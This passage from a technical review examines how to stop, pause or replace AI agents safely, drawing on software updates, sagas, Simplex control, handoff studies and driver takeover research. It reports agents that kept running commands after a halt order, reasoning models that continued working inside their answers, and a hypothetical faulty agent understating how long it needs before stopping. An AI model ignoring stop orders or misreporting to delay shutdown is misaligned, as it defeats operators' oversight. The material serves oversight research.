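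A later condition, *version consistency*, fixes this problem by requiring each job to use the same version of a component from start to finish. The engineer may therefore replace the directory before A's lookup or after B's, but not between them. In the simulation, components met this condition for about 75 hours, twice as long as they were quiescent.

Engineers also have to choose how to reach a safe point. Sokolowski and colleagues compared four methods, and the averages below are taken across the safety conditions they tested. A run without an update took about 16 minutes.

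| Method | Time before the update could start | Extra time until a run finished |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for a safe point to occur by chance | 40 hours | under half a minute |
| Hold back new tasks on the component (without tranquillity) | 6 minutes | under 2 minutes |
| Hold back new runs that need the component | 11 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Run the old and new versions side by side | half a minute | none |

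Waiting hardly disturbs the work, but 40 hours is a long time to leave a security hole open. Running both versions gives the best figures, if the component can support it. However, the old version keeps running until it finishes its jobs, so this method is a poor choice when the old version is doing the damage.

The wait can also be much longer than the average. *A Study of Dynamic Software Update Quiescence for Multithreaded Programs* notes that several researchers have warned of indefinite delay if an update must wait until every thread has reached a suitable point. One practical answer is a deadline. Jade's *Quietpoints and Long Transactions* explains that the Jade database holds back new transactions while it waits for a quiet moment, but only up to a set limit. If no quiet moment comes in time, the database lets transactions start again and reports an error. That is a sensible default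 for routine maintenance, but if an agent is doing harm, the operator would probably want it stopped when the time runs out.

Updates that don't change what a component does need much less care and can be applied whenever the component is idle. Sokolowski and colleagues estimate that at least 60% of component updates are like this, and often more than 90%. But they counted how often a change to a shared code repository left a given component's files alone, so the figures mostly describe components that developers redeployed unchanged. The definition of such an update also requires a guarantee that the new version gives the same results as the old one. Nobody can guarantee that for a new language model, so replacing the model behind an agent should not be treated as this kind of update.

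### Atomic transactions and sagas

Interrupting a job at the right moment protects it if it will continue afterward. Anyone who ends the job for good also has to deal with the effects of the work already done.

Databases handle interruptions with *atomic transactions*, which take effect completely or not at all. To move $500 between two accounts, a database subtracts it from one and adds it to the other, but keeps both changes provisional until it can make them permanent together. If the power fails before then, the database discards both. Nobody outside the transaction sees a half-finished transfer, so every moment is a safe point to stop.

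This works only if one system controls everything the transaction touches and can make other users wait. A task that runs for hours could block other people's work for hours, and an airline won't stop everyone else from booking seats while one customer's agent looks for a hotel. Transactional software for AI agents has the same limit when an agent acts on systems that belong to other people.

Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed the *saga* in 1987 for long tasks of this kind. A saga divides the task into steps T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ. Each step is an atomic transaction and takes effect immediately. Each also has a compensation, C₁, C₂ and so on. The system aims to guarantee one of two results:

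- T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ (the whole task), or
- T₁, …, Tⱼ, Cⱼ, …, C₁ (the first j steps, followed by their compensations in reverse order).

Sokolowski and colleagues give the example of booking a hotel, a car and a flight for a trip. If the flight booking fails, the system cancels the car and then the hotel. It would do the same if the traveller stopped the task at that point. Sagas therefore make the timing of a stop less important, provided that something is still running after the stop to carry out these compensations. In Shavit and colleagues' meeting example, a separate script does this.

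Cancellation steps make the timing of a patch more important. Suppose the agent has booked the hotel and is now booking the car. The hotel software is idle and looks safe to patch. But if the new version uses a different format for booking numbers and the car booking then fails, the instruction to cancel the hotel may match no booking, or may cancel somebody else's. An engineer who checks only what the system is doing now will miss this problem, because most trips never need the cancellation. Version consistency rules out the patch because it covers every step that might still happen.

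A saga gives a weaker guarantee than an atomic transaction because other people can see and act on the effects of each step before the saga has finished. If an agent books the last room in a hotel and cancels it an hour later, the hotel gets its room back, but a family it turned away in the meantime may have gone elsewhere. Compensations, the actions meant to undo earlier steps, can also fail or expire. A hotel might allow free cancellation only until six o'clock, so a task that was safe to stop at five may be expensive to stop at seven, even if the agent has done nothing in between.

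Sagas can't fully undo a step such as sending a message, which the agent can correct but not take back. The usual remedy is to put such a step last, after every step that might fail. If somebody stops the task before that step, compensations can undo the completed steps, and after it the task is finished.

This doesn't work if a task has two irreversible steps, because after the first, the agent can't go back and may be unable to go forward. Suppose an agent has to pay a supplier and notify a regulator, and can reverse neither. If it stops between the two, it leaves a partial effect that no compensation removes. Designers can put the step that is more likely to fail first and make sure that something keeps retrying the second, even after a stop. The safest response to an interruption between the steps may be to finish the task by another route.

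### The Simplex architecture

Unlike a database, an aircraft in flight can't be paused while an engineer works on it. A physical system may therefore have no quiescent moment until its work is over, so the person interrupting it needs something that can take control immediately.

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture for this problem. It pairs a complex controller, which performs better but is too complicated for anyone to prove safe, with a simple one that engineers have verified keeps the system out of danger. A monitor checks the state of the machine many times a second and chooses which controller's commands to use. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) divides the machine's possible states into operational states, where it does its normal work, mishap states, where it causes damage or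 injury, and hazardous states in between. The safety margin is the shortest distance from an operational state to a mishap, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff.

The simple controller has to take over while it can still bring the system to safety. *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis* (Crenshaw, 2008) gives the example of a car that is 3 metres from a wall and driving towards it at 3 metres per second. The car is safe at that moment, but it will hit the wall in a second if it keeps going at that speed. Crenshaw's test is whether the simple controller could still keep the car safe after the car carries out the complex controller's current command.

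The latest moment for the switch is easy to calculate. Suppose the car is travelling at 3 metres per second and the simple controller can brake at 3 metres per second squared. The car needs v²/2a = 9/6 = 1.5 metres to stop. If the monitor checks every 0.2 seconds, the car can travel another 0.6 metres before the next check, so the monitor has to switch controllers whenever it finds the car within 2.1 metres of the wall. At 6 metres per second, that distance rises to 6 + 1.2 = 7.2 metres. An operator who waits for a convenient moment could easily use up that distance, whereas waiting a few seconds for an invoice agent to finish a payment usually makes stopping safer.

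Sha and colleagues demonstrated the idea with a computer that balanced a rod upright on a moving cart. They invited audience members to change the control software while it ran and to insert any bugs they liked. They report that these changes could improve the balancing but never make it worse. *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process.

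A more elaborate version also protects against a faulty or malicious computer. One of three computers leads and controls the machine, while the other two check whether its behaviour stays within agreed limits, without relying on the leader's own assessment of its performance. If they find a violation, they remove the leader and one of them takes over. Sha and colleagues state a theorem that this happens within two sampling periods after the violation becomes detectable, which is 40 milliseconds if readings are taken every 20 milliseconds.

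These guarantees depend on the monitor receiving accurate information about the machine's state. As Crenshaw points out, Simplex could not have kept the rod upright if a sensor had given false readings. The guarantees also depend on the simple controller suiting the machine's current condition. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a machine responds, so that a controller designed for the intact machine no longer works, and they propose a modified architecture for this case. In *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers*, Mehmood, Bak and colleagues (2021) drop the requirement that engineers verify the backup controller in advance, and rely instead on checks while the system is running.

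Sometimes the whole computer needs a restart, which briefly stops both controllers. Jagtap, Abdi and colleagues (2018) designed a controller that can keep a machine in a safe region through repeated restarts, as long as it sends the machine a fresh command at least once after each one. The machine's own physics keeps it safe in the meantime, so an operator can restart the computer without bringing the machine to rest.

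Simplex suits an AI agent only if something much simpler can do an acceptable version of its job for a while. A simple controller can often brake a car, and it can hold all outgoing money in a payment system. It is much less clear what the simple controller would be for an agent halfway through negotiating a contract or advising someone in an emergency.

### Bumpless transfer

A mode switch can do harm even if both controllers work, because the new one may suddenly change the command. Engineers call a switch without such a jolt *bumpless transfer*. According to an engineer quoted on ISA Interchange, a blog of the International Society of Automation, the term usually means that when a person takes over from the controller, the output to the machine stays where it was. When the controller takes over from a person, its target matches the current reading, and its output stays the same until the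 target or the reading changes.

*PID Control with Bumpless Transfer*, a set of course notes, demonstrates the problem with a small heater. A person sets the power to 50%, which brings the heater to about 50°C, and then turns on an automatic controller to keep it there. The controller adds three terms, which depend on the current temperature, the error accumulated over time and how fast the temperature is changing. With the settings in the notes, the temperature term at 50°C is −2 × 50 = −100. In steady operation, the accumulated term would have grown to +150, bringing the total to the correct power of 50%. But a controller that has just started has accumulated nothing, so its output at 50°C would be about −100%, and the heater would switch off even though the temperature was right.

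The solution in the notes is to run the controller in the background while the person is still in charge. The controller tracks the power the person has chosen and adjusts its accumulated term to match, here to +150, so that its first command is also 50%. According to the notes, the controller's target should also equal the current temperature at the moment of the switch, as when a driver sets cruise control at the car's present speed, and the system should be at or near a steady state.

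Simplex uses a similar procedure to replace one piece of software with another. The new unit starts up and receives live data, but the system only monitors its output. When the output has settled, the system switches from the old unit to the new one. If several units must change together, it waits until all of them have settled, switches them simultaneously, and goes back to the old ones if any switch fails. A company could replace an invoice agent the same way, by letting the new agent read the same invoices as the old one and propose payments for a day before it can make any.

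A bumpless transfer can still be unsafe because it preserves whatever was happening before. If a car is going too fast when cruise control takes over, it will keep going too fast. The new controller can also inherit errors in the information the old one passes to it. Sha and colleagues allow the new controller to take its starting information either from the old controller or from the machine's sensors. If the operator is replacing the old controller because it may be faulty, the sensors are the better source. Similarly, a new invoice agent would read the bank's records instead of the old agent's summary.

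### A rule for timing a stop

An operator who knows where the next safe point is still has to decide whether to wait for it. The rule below is an illustration with invented figures, not a result from the literature. Stop the agent at once if

h × T > C_now − C_safe,

where h is the expected harm per minute if the agent continues, T is the number of minutes until the next safe point, C_now is the cost of stopping immediately, and C_safe is the cost of stopping at the safe point.

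Suppose that stopping an agent in the middle of a database migration would cost $5,000 in repairs, while stopping it at a safe point ten minutes later would cost $200. Waiting saves $4,800, so it is worthwhile only if the agent does less than $480 of harm a minute. If the operator had prepared a fallback that cut the cost of an immediate stop to $1,000, the threshold would fall to $80 a minute, and much less harm would justify stopping the agent immediately. Lowering the threshold in this way is the practical value of what Carey and Everitt call caution.

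Often the operator only suspects a fault. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of being faulty and would do no harm if healthy. The expected harm is then a fifth of what a faulty agent would do, so a faulty agent would have to do more than $480/0.2 = $2,400 of harm a minute to justify an immediate stop. If a faulty agent would do $1,000 of harm a minute, the operator should wait unless the chance of a fault is above 48%.

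A quick check can be better than either stopping now or waiting for the safe point. If a faulty agent would do $3,000 of harm a minute, the expected harm is $600 a minute, and under the rule the operator should stop now, at a cost of $5,000. Suppose someone can find out within a minute whether the agent is faulty, at an average cost of $600 in harm during that minute. The operator then stops a faulty agent immediately and a healthy one at the safe point, which costs another 0.2 × $5,000 + 0.8 × $200 = $1,160 on average. The total is $1,760, about a third of the cost of stopping without checking.

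The length of the wait may also be uncertain. Suppose the agent is certainly doing $200 of harm a minute. There is a 90% chance that the next safe point is 5 minutes away, and a 10% chance that a task is stuck and the safe point is 100 minutes away. The average wait is 14.5 minutes, so waiting costs 14.5 × 200 + 200 = $3,100 on average, which is still less than the $5,000 cost of stopping immediately. But if 5 minutes pass without a safe point, the operator can conclude that it is another 95 minutes away. The agent would do $19,000 of harm in that time, so stopping immediately is now much cheaper.

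The best plan is therefore to wait for 5 minutes and then stop the agent regardless. This costs 5 × 200 + 0.9 × 200 + 0.1 × 5,000 = $1,680 on average. Waiting without a deadline is worthwhile only if the agent does less than about $330 of harm a minute, but setting a deadline raises that limit to $864.

The estimate of ten minutes may come from the agent under suspicion. Suppose again that there is a 20% chance of a fault and that a faulty agent does $1,000 of harm a minute. A healthy agent that reports ten minutes needs ten, but a faulty one reports ten and takes sixty. If the operator trusts the report, they expect 0.2 × 1,000 × 10 = $2,000 of harm and wait. The expected harm is actually 0.2 × 1,000 × 60 = $12,000, so the operator should have stopped the agent at once.

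Averaging the two waits doesn't correct the mistake. The average is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 60 = 20 minutes, which suggests $4,000 of harm and again favours waiting. All the harm happens when the agent is faulty, so only the length of the wait in that case matters. If an agent earned its long record of accurate estimates while it was working properly, that record is weak evidence that its estimates are accurate when it is faulty. This applies to its estimates of both the wait and the cost of an immediate stop.

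Ideally, the operator would get both figures from a source other than the agent. In Sokolowski and colleagues' design, the software that runs each job tracks which components the job has used and might still need, so the components don't have to report this themselves. If the operator has only the agent's figures, the operator can give it the ten minutes it asked for and stop it when they run out. In the example, this costs 0.2 × (10,000 + 5,000) + 0.8 × 200 = $3,160 on average, compared with $5,000 for stopping now and $12,200 for waiting as long as the agent takes. The operator should refuse any request for more time, because a healthy agent would have finished within the ten minutes.

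## Experiments on AI agents interrupted during tasks

To choose when to stop an agent, an operator needs to know how much would be lost by stopping it now or a few minutes later. Experiments could measure both losses, but few researchers have tried. They have mostly studied interruptions in which a user sends a working agent a new message and lets it continue.

### Changing the request midway

*When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) introduces InterruptBench, a set of 165 tasks on realistic copies of websites, including a forum, an online shop and a map. The researchers first let the agent work on an incomplete, mistaken or overly strict version of the request and count its actions. Then they replay the run and insert a message from the user 60% of the way through. The message adds a missing detail, corrects a mistake or withdraws a condition. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote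 the messages, and the researchers checked that the agent needed each one to get the right answer.

The table gives the share of tasks that each model completed after one message.

| Model | Detail added | Mistake corrected | Condition withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
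| Qwen3-235B | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |
| The same models without the message | 8–13% | 1–5% | 13–30% |

Most of the successes came within ten actions of the new message, so an agent that hasn't adapted to it by then probably won't. After an added detail, Opus completed about 50% of the tasks within ten actions and 55% within 30. Over the same span, Sonnet went from 40% to 44% and Haiku from 33% to 38%.

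These models are about a year old, and current ones would probably do better. It is also hard to say how much of the failure is due to the interruption, because the comparison runs never received the message and no agent had the full request from the start. Some of the tasks may have been too hard.

One failure does come from the interruption itself. An agent was comparing walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to a university when the user asked it to start from a different place. It acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the map's search form, so it reported times for the wrong journey.

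A message that added a detail barely changed how many actions the models took, but it made them write more. Haiku produced about 1,700 extra tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), or 44% more than without the message. Sonnet produced 671 extra and Opus only 138. When the message corrected a mistake or withdrew a condition, most models wrote less than without it, presumably because they stopped looking for something that wasn't there.

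Sometimes the message ruined a task that the agent would otherwise have completed. This happened in 70 of 2,970 runs across all models and message types, which Zou and colleagues call rare. But the agents succeeded without the message in only 335 cases, so about one in five of those successes turned into a failure. Some of these failures may be due to chance, since an agent can pass a task once and fail it the next time. In the four cases where an added detail ruined a task for Sonnet, the model took about 22 more actions on average than in the run that succeeded.

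Zou and colleagues also varied the timing. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the message came 20% of the way through and 57% when it came at 80%, while DeepSeek's completion rate fell from 30% to 24%. The researchers conclude that large models can reuse their work from before a late interruption, while smaller ones get stuck on outdated assumptions. The evidence for this is weak. Sonnet, a fairly large model, fell from 47% to 42%, and the published results for Haiku are identical to DeepSeek's on every website at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

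In another test, the agents needed three separate messages to get the whole request. Opus's success rate rose from 5% with none of the messages to 42% with all three. DeepSeek's rate fell slightly with the third message, from 21.2% to 20.6%.

A more basic limit of InterruptBench is that its messages only give the agent new information. None of them is an instruction to stop, and none invalidates the progress the agent has made. An agent that scores well is good at taking in new facts, but might still be very bad at stopping safely or cancelling a booking.

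StreamBench, a test by Zhai and colleagues, comes closer to testing how an agent undoes its work. Its tasks involve 12 to 15 steps of planning an event, arranging travel or publishing a report, and the user's message contradicts something the agent has already done. Their software finds the earliest action that conflicts with the new request and that the agent can't exactly reverse. It then restores the agent's memory to just before that action, compensates for what the agent did from that point on, and continues. In 1,008 runs with DeepSeek-V3, this method did about as well as starting over and wasted about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

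The method also cancels later actions that were still fine. If an agent has booked a venue and then a photographer, and the user now wants a different venue on the same day, the agent cancels the photographer too. That matters little in StreamBench, where the tools are simulated, but a real photographer might take another job before the agent rebooks.

### Telling a model to stop

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) gave models without tools maths and programming problems, and interrupted their working at points between 10% and 90% of its usual length. When forced to answer immediately, the models generally gave better answers the later they were interrupted. But after an early interruption on a hard problem, some kept reasoning inside the answer, which could be ten times its normal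 length. In programming tasks, they often did this in the code comments.

When asked to hurry on hard tasks, some models abandoned their reasoning almost at once and gave a wrong answer, which lowered accuracy by up to 30%. When new information corrected the problem late in the task, accuracy fell by up to 60%, often because the model doubted the correction and kept working on the original problem.

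Wu and colleagues partly fixed this by adding a sentence, in the model's own voice, saying it had verified the update. This solved the problem on easier maths but not on the hardest maths or on programming. The added sentence would presumably also make a forged update more convincing. The models were mostly small, with publicly available weights, because companies don't let outsiders edit a commercial model's reasoning while it runs.

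Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested an actual order to halt. An agent logged into a server to check its disk space, memory and workload. After its first or second command, it received a message telling it to stop issuing commands and report what it had done. Two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, did not stop in any of 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, essentially the rest of the job.

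The message's location affected only whether the agents mentioned it. In half of the runs, it came at the end of a command's output, and the agents never acknowledged it. Ignoring it there is partly sensible, since attackers can plant instructions in such output. In the other half, it came as an ordinary message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it all 20 times but still finished the job. Gemini 2.5 Flash, by contrast, stopped in 80% of its runs, so obedience depends heavily on the model.

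Munirathinam then had a separate program watch for the halt message and end the agent's loop. This worked in all 120 runs, across six models, while asking the agent to stop worked in 23% of runs on the same task. An operator who needs an agent to stop should therefore have a way to stop it that doesn't depend on the agent following instructions.

But the task only involved reading information, so stopping the agent was safe at any moment, and the program that ended the loop didn't have to check what the agent was doing. If the agent had been paying invoices, the same program would have stopped it even in the middle of a payment.

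### Resuming the work or replacing the model

A pause is only useful if the agent can pick up where it left off. *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026) tested this with five voice agents that were reading out the results of a task when the user interrupted. They resumed 74% of the time after a request to pause but only 49% after a side question, although they had instructions to resume in both cases. OpenAI's GPT Live 1.0 left out none of the remaining information after a pause and 7% after a question. Realtime 2 resumed after 5% of pauses and never after a question. To resume properly, a voice agent has to know how much the user heard, which may be less than it had prepared to say. An invoice agent has the same problem if it has sent a payment request and doesn't know whether the bank received it.

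Operators may also want to replace the model, for example because a cheap one is struggling. Ganz, Shpigel Nacson and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Handoff Tax*, using 58,000 runs on 500 programming tasks. They switched between a weaker and a stronger model after a set number of steps, testing seven different switch points. About 5% of the starting model's runs on tasks of similar difficulty had finished by the earliest switch point, and about half had finished by the latest. The model pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with Claude Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol. The table shows success rates and average costs per task for switching from the weaker model to the stronger one.

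| Approach | Claude success | Claude cost | GPT success | GPT cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model only | 61% | $0.40 | 59% | $0.06 |
| Stronger model only | 79% | $0.72 | 84% | $0.47 |
| Switch, passing on files and full record | 69% | $1.61 | 68% | $0.36 |
| Switch, passing on files only | 72% | $0.81 | 80% | $0.50 |
| Discard the work and restart with the stronger model | 79% | $0.90 | 84% | $0.51 |

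Many products pass everything from the weaker model to the stronger one by default, but this recovered less than half of the gap between the two models. For Claude, it was also the most expensive option in the table. The stronger model did better when it saw the edited files without the weaker model's account of them, and best when it started over.

Switching from the stronger model to the weaker one gave the opposite result. Claude succeeded 66% of the time with the stronger model's full record and 61% without it, and GPT succeeded 81% and 75% of the time. A good record helps the successor, but a record full of mistakes seems to mislead it. This supports the advice from control engineering that a new controller should get its starting information from the sensors if the old controller may be faulty.

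The figures for restarting don't apply to every job. Ganz and colleagues could throw away the weaker model's edits because the code existed only in a test environment. They also assumed that a restarted model would do exactly as well as one that had the task from the beginning. But if an agent has already paid half of a batch of invoices, its replacement has to deal with those payments.

In *Handoff Debt*, KC and Budathoki (2026) measured how much work an agent has to repeat when it takes over an interrupted task. They interrupted coding agents at 181 points in 75 tasks and gave the unfinished files to one of three models. Some successors got only the files, while others also got the full log or a set of notes. Compared with the files alone, adding the log cut the median number of steps by 57–59%, and adding notes cut it by 20–46%. Success rates improved less, and with notes, only one of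 the three models succeeded significantly more often.

This doesn't contradict Ganz and colleagues, because the successors here were roughly the same size as the models they replaced, rather than much stronger. *AgentBaton* (2026) also found that the direction of the switch matters. When a more capable model took over, it did better if it received the earlier work as a log file instead of directly in its context (the text it processes as it works).

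Successors with only the files needed the most steps when the first agent was interrupted just after it had seen a test fail and made one attempt to fix it. The median was between 122 and 191 steps, depending on the model. The files showed the attempted fix but not which test had failed or why the agent had made that change. If an operator has to stop a coding agent at such a moment, even a short note would save its successor a lot of work.

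### Holding back irreversible actions

Another approach is to let the agent work but delay its irreversible actions, so that an interruption does less damage whenever it comes. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis et al., 2026) presents a system that places a small program called an adapter between the agent and each tool. The adapter labels every action by whether it is reversible.

Suppose an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. Atomix makes the bookings immediately because it can cancel them. It holds the email in a queue and notifies the agent. Once the agent has finished and no earlier task can still change the same bookings, Atomix *commits* the work, meaning it treats the bookings as final and sends the email. If something fails before then, it deletes the email and cancels the bookings, as in the sagas described earlier.

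In a test of recovery, tool calls failed at random in a simulated retail service. Some failed before taking effect, and others failed after taking effect but before returning a result. Each call had a 30% chance of failing, far more than would be expected in practice. Atomix completed 17 of 30 tasks (57%) with no duplicated or leftover effects, while six alternatives, including ordinary compensation, completed between 0% and 7%. But a simpler method, which returns to a saved point and replays the work from there, completed 16 of 30, so Atomix had no clear advantage over it on this test.

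The methods differed when a task involved sending an email. In 500 trials, the task failed or someone vetoed it before the email should have gone out. Atomix sent no emails in these trials. The replay method sent 200 and ordinary compensation sent 400, since cancelling a booking doesn't recall a message. Two older methods also sent none, but they needed more custom code for each tool. In another 500 trials where the email was supposed to go out, every system delivered it every time.

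Zero out of 500 is a good result, though the 95% confidence interval extends to a failure rate of 0.74%. At that rate, a company that cancelled 10,000 such messages a year would send about 74 of them by mistake. Mislabelling is a bigger worry, because Atomix sent 300 of the 500 when the researchers deliberately gave the email the wrong label. Labels are easy to get wrong, as Waghmare and Sufi's ratings of tools showed.

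*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar delay to catch harm that no single step reveals. An agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and post the summary to a company chat. Each step looks normal, but together they leak the password. Cordon makes file changes in a temporary copy and holds outgoing messages in an outbox. Before releasing anything, it traces where the information came from and checks the whole chain of steps against the user's permissions.

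The researchers built 45 workflows that each led to a harmful action, such as deleting many files or sending out a secret. Without protection, the agent carried out all 45. Nine existing kinds of defence, each tried on five workflows, prevented 14 of the harmful actions, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45 in time. This result is less impressive because the same team designed the workflows around the risks that Cordon checks for. Agents did as well with Cordon as without it on two sets of ordinary tasks.

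Cordon's rollback also worked well. In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, it fully restored the files in about 4 milliseconds, and the task could continue every time. Two standard commands in Git, a program that tracks versions of files, left a median of 73 differences, and the task could never continue. With a clean-up command added, it could continue in 12 of the 15 trials. These results apply only to files on the agent's own machine. Once Cordon has released a message, it can only record what happened and help with compensation.

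Cordon also has rules for crashes. If a command may have partly run, Cordon flags the command for manual review. If a message may have gone out, Cordon doesn't resend it without evidence that the first attempt failed. These rules would prevent the double payment that can follow a badly timed restart, though someone still has to find out whether the bank made the first payment.

### When nobody knows whether an action happened

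That uncertainty is the hardest part of recovery. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists eight ways a task can leave the world in the wrong state even if its individual steps seem fine. Three of them start with an unknown outcome.

Suppose a shop's agent tries to charge a customer $500, and an operator cuts its connection before the payment company replies. If the agent tries the charge again, the customer may pay twice. If it assumes the payment worked and ships the goods, the shop may never get paid. A refund is safe only if the agent first confirms that the payment went through. Otherwise, it may give away $500 that the customer never paid.

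Even a more capable agent can't solve this alone. Trofimov and Novikov argue that the payment company has to help, for example by letting the agent look up the charge, or by accepting a reference number so that a repeated request returns the original result instead of charging again. Without such help, the agent can wait, but the task stays unfinished.

Other failures can happen even when every outcome is known. An agent with a budget of €1,500 books a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time. Both bookings succeed, but together they exceed the budget by €100. The agent cancels the hotel and finds that the flight is non-refundable. In another case, an agent withdraws an offer to a supplier who has already acted on it.

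Atomix and Cordon deal with parts of the list. Both can hold back a message until the task is settled and compensate for many actions if the task fails. They protect only partly against unknown outcomes, depending on how the tools behave, and they can't control what an outsider does after seeing an action. Software of this kind also can't release two irreversible actions on different services as a single step. If Atomix sends a payment and then can't deliver the notice that should go with it, it can only report that half of the job is done.

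Tools rarely supply the information that would help. Trofimov and Novikov examined the labels on 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The standard has a label for whether repeating a call is safe, but none for how to check an outcome or compensate for an action. About 26% of the tools had no labels at all, and only 12.9% had a meaningful label for whether they could destroy something. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools, apparently from a single template, so the typical publisher labels its tools at even lower rates than these.

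Research on recovery is also scarce. *Always-On Agents* classified 435 works on agents that keep information between tasks. While 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, only 27 offered any form of rollback, and none reported how often recovery worked after the stored information had become corrupted, or what resources it took. The searches deliberately included rollback and related topics, so the true share may be even lower. The survey counted publications, including benchmarks and other surveys, so it is a poor guide to how many commercial products can roll back.

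### Delay and live work

Holding actions back suits an invoice agent, since a supplier rarely minds if a payment goes out an hour later. It is a bad fit for an agent that monitors patients, because an alarm is an irreversible message that has to go out immediately, or for one that drives a car, because braking can't wait. Even in office work, an agent negotiating a price has to send an offer before it can learn the reply. The tests of Atomix and Cordon measured delays, but no one in them was harmed by a late action, so they provide decent evidence about work that can wait but very little about urgent work.

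The experiments also don't measure the two costs an operator needs to know to decide when to stop an agent. To measure them, researchers could give agents a test company with real bank and email accounts, stop some at random moments and others at the next safe point, and add up the cost of repairs. An operator could start with a smaller test by interrupting an agent on a copy of the company's own systems and timing how long staff take to work out what it had done.

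## Studies of people who take over from automation

When an agent is interrupted, a person often has to continue its work. The interruption then has to wait until that person is ready, unless something else keeps things stable in the meantime. Researchers have studied how much notice people need to take over from cars that drive themselves part of the time and hand back control in situations they can't handle.

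### How quickly drivers respond

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies, with 4,556 participants in total. Nearly all used simulators, and five used real cars. Takeover time starts when the car asks the driver to take over or a hazard appears, and ends when the driver brakes, steers or presses a button. Many researchers count a response once the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of the way.

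The studies reported 520 average takeover times, from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. The table shows how much longer drivers took on average when researchers changed only one condition.

| Condition | Extra time |
|---|---|
| A visual request only, instead of one with sound | 1.4 seconds |
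| Long notice instead of short | 1.4 seconds |
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.3 seconds |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.2 seconds |
| First takeover instead of second | 1.0 seconds |
| No request at all | 0.6 seconds |
| No way to anticipate the request | 0.5 seconds |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.5 seconds |
| Reading or watching something hands-free | 0.3 seconds |

Some of these figures, including those for closed eyes and visual requests, come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect. The practice effect is probably the most useful finding for anyone planning a handover, because drivers took over about a second faster after a single rehearsal.

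Average response times are a poor guide to the slowest drivers, who are the most likely to crash. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles by Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), lists one group of young drivers who were reading when asked to take over. They took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, a common shape for reaction times, about one in 20 would take more than seven seconds and one in 100 more than 9.6. Some of them could have responded faster, since the situation wasn't urgent. But the published averages leave out people who never responded, which makes drivers look faster than they are. Zhang and colleagues warn against using their results to decide how much notice is safe.

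### Responding before understanding

A driver can grab the wheel before understanding the traffic. According to Liang and colleagues, the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready barely varies between situations, possibly because this is mostly a reflex. Drivers take longer to find the other vehicles, judge what they are doing and choose between braking and steering.

Drivers with plenty of notice tend to check the mirrors or adjust their seat before taking control, so longer notice leads to longer takeover times and usually to better driving. Drivers with little notice take control before doing these things. Several of the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed found fast responses that involved dangerously hard braking or steering, so a short takeover time can be a sign of unsafe driving.

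Experiments commonly give drivers seven seconds' notice before they must take over. This is more than twice the average takeover time, yet a 2013 study found that drivers given seven seconds still understood the situation poorly. Liang and colleagues propose setting the notice to the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer. They compared the notice recommended in earlier studies with the time drivers took to respond, and found an average buffer of 6 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds. They suggest the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time.

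This estimate may be too low. In eight of the 11 studies in the table of recommendations, researchers recommended at least the longest notice they had tested, so drivers might have done better with more time. However, drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm and ignore it. One study found that seven seconds' notice was too long at 80 km/h but suitable at 100 to 130 km/h.

In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads, in cars whose drivers must watch the road throughout and can take over without being asked. In 2,031 of them, the car was closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. They measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to hit each other if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five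 seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked during the takeover, the time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch, on average.

This means that the danger often peaks after the handover has formally happened, though it doesn't mean that the drivers made things worse. The cars were already closing in, brakes take time to work, and nobody knows what the automation would have done if the driver had left it on. The danger could also peak after a clerk takes over from an invoice agent, so the hold on outgoing payments should stay in place until the clerk knows which payments have gone out, not just until the clerk has logged in.

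### Letting people choose the moment

The person taking over is usually busy with something else, and interrupting that work can also do harm. McFarlane (2002), in *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People*, gives the example of a Northwest Airlines crew preparing to leave Detroit. An air traffic controller interrupted their checklist with new taxiing instructions. The crew never went back to the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

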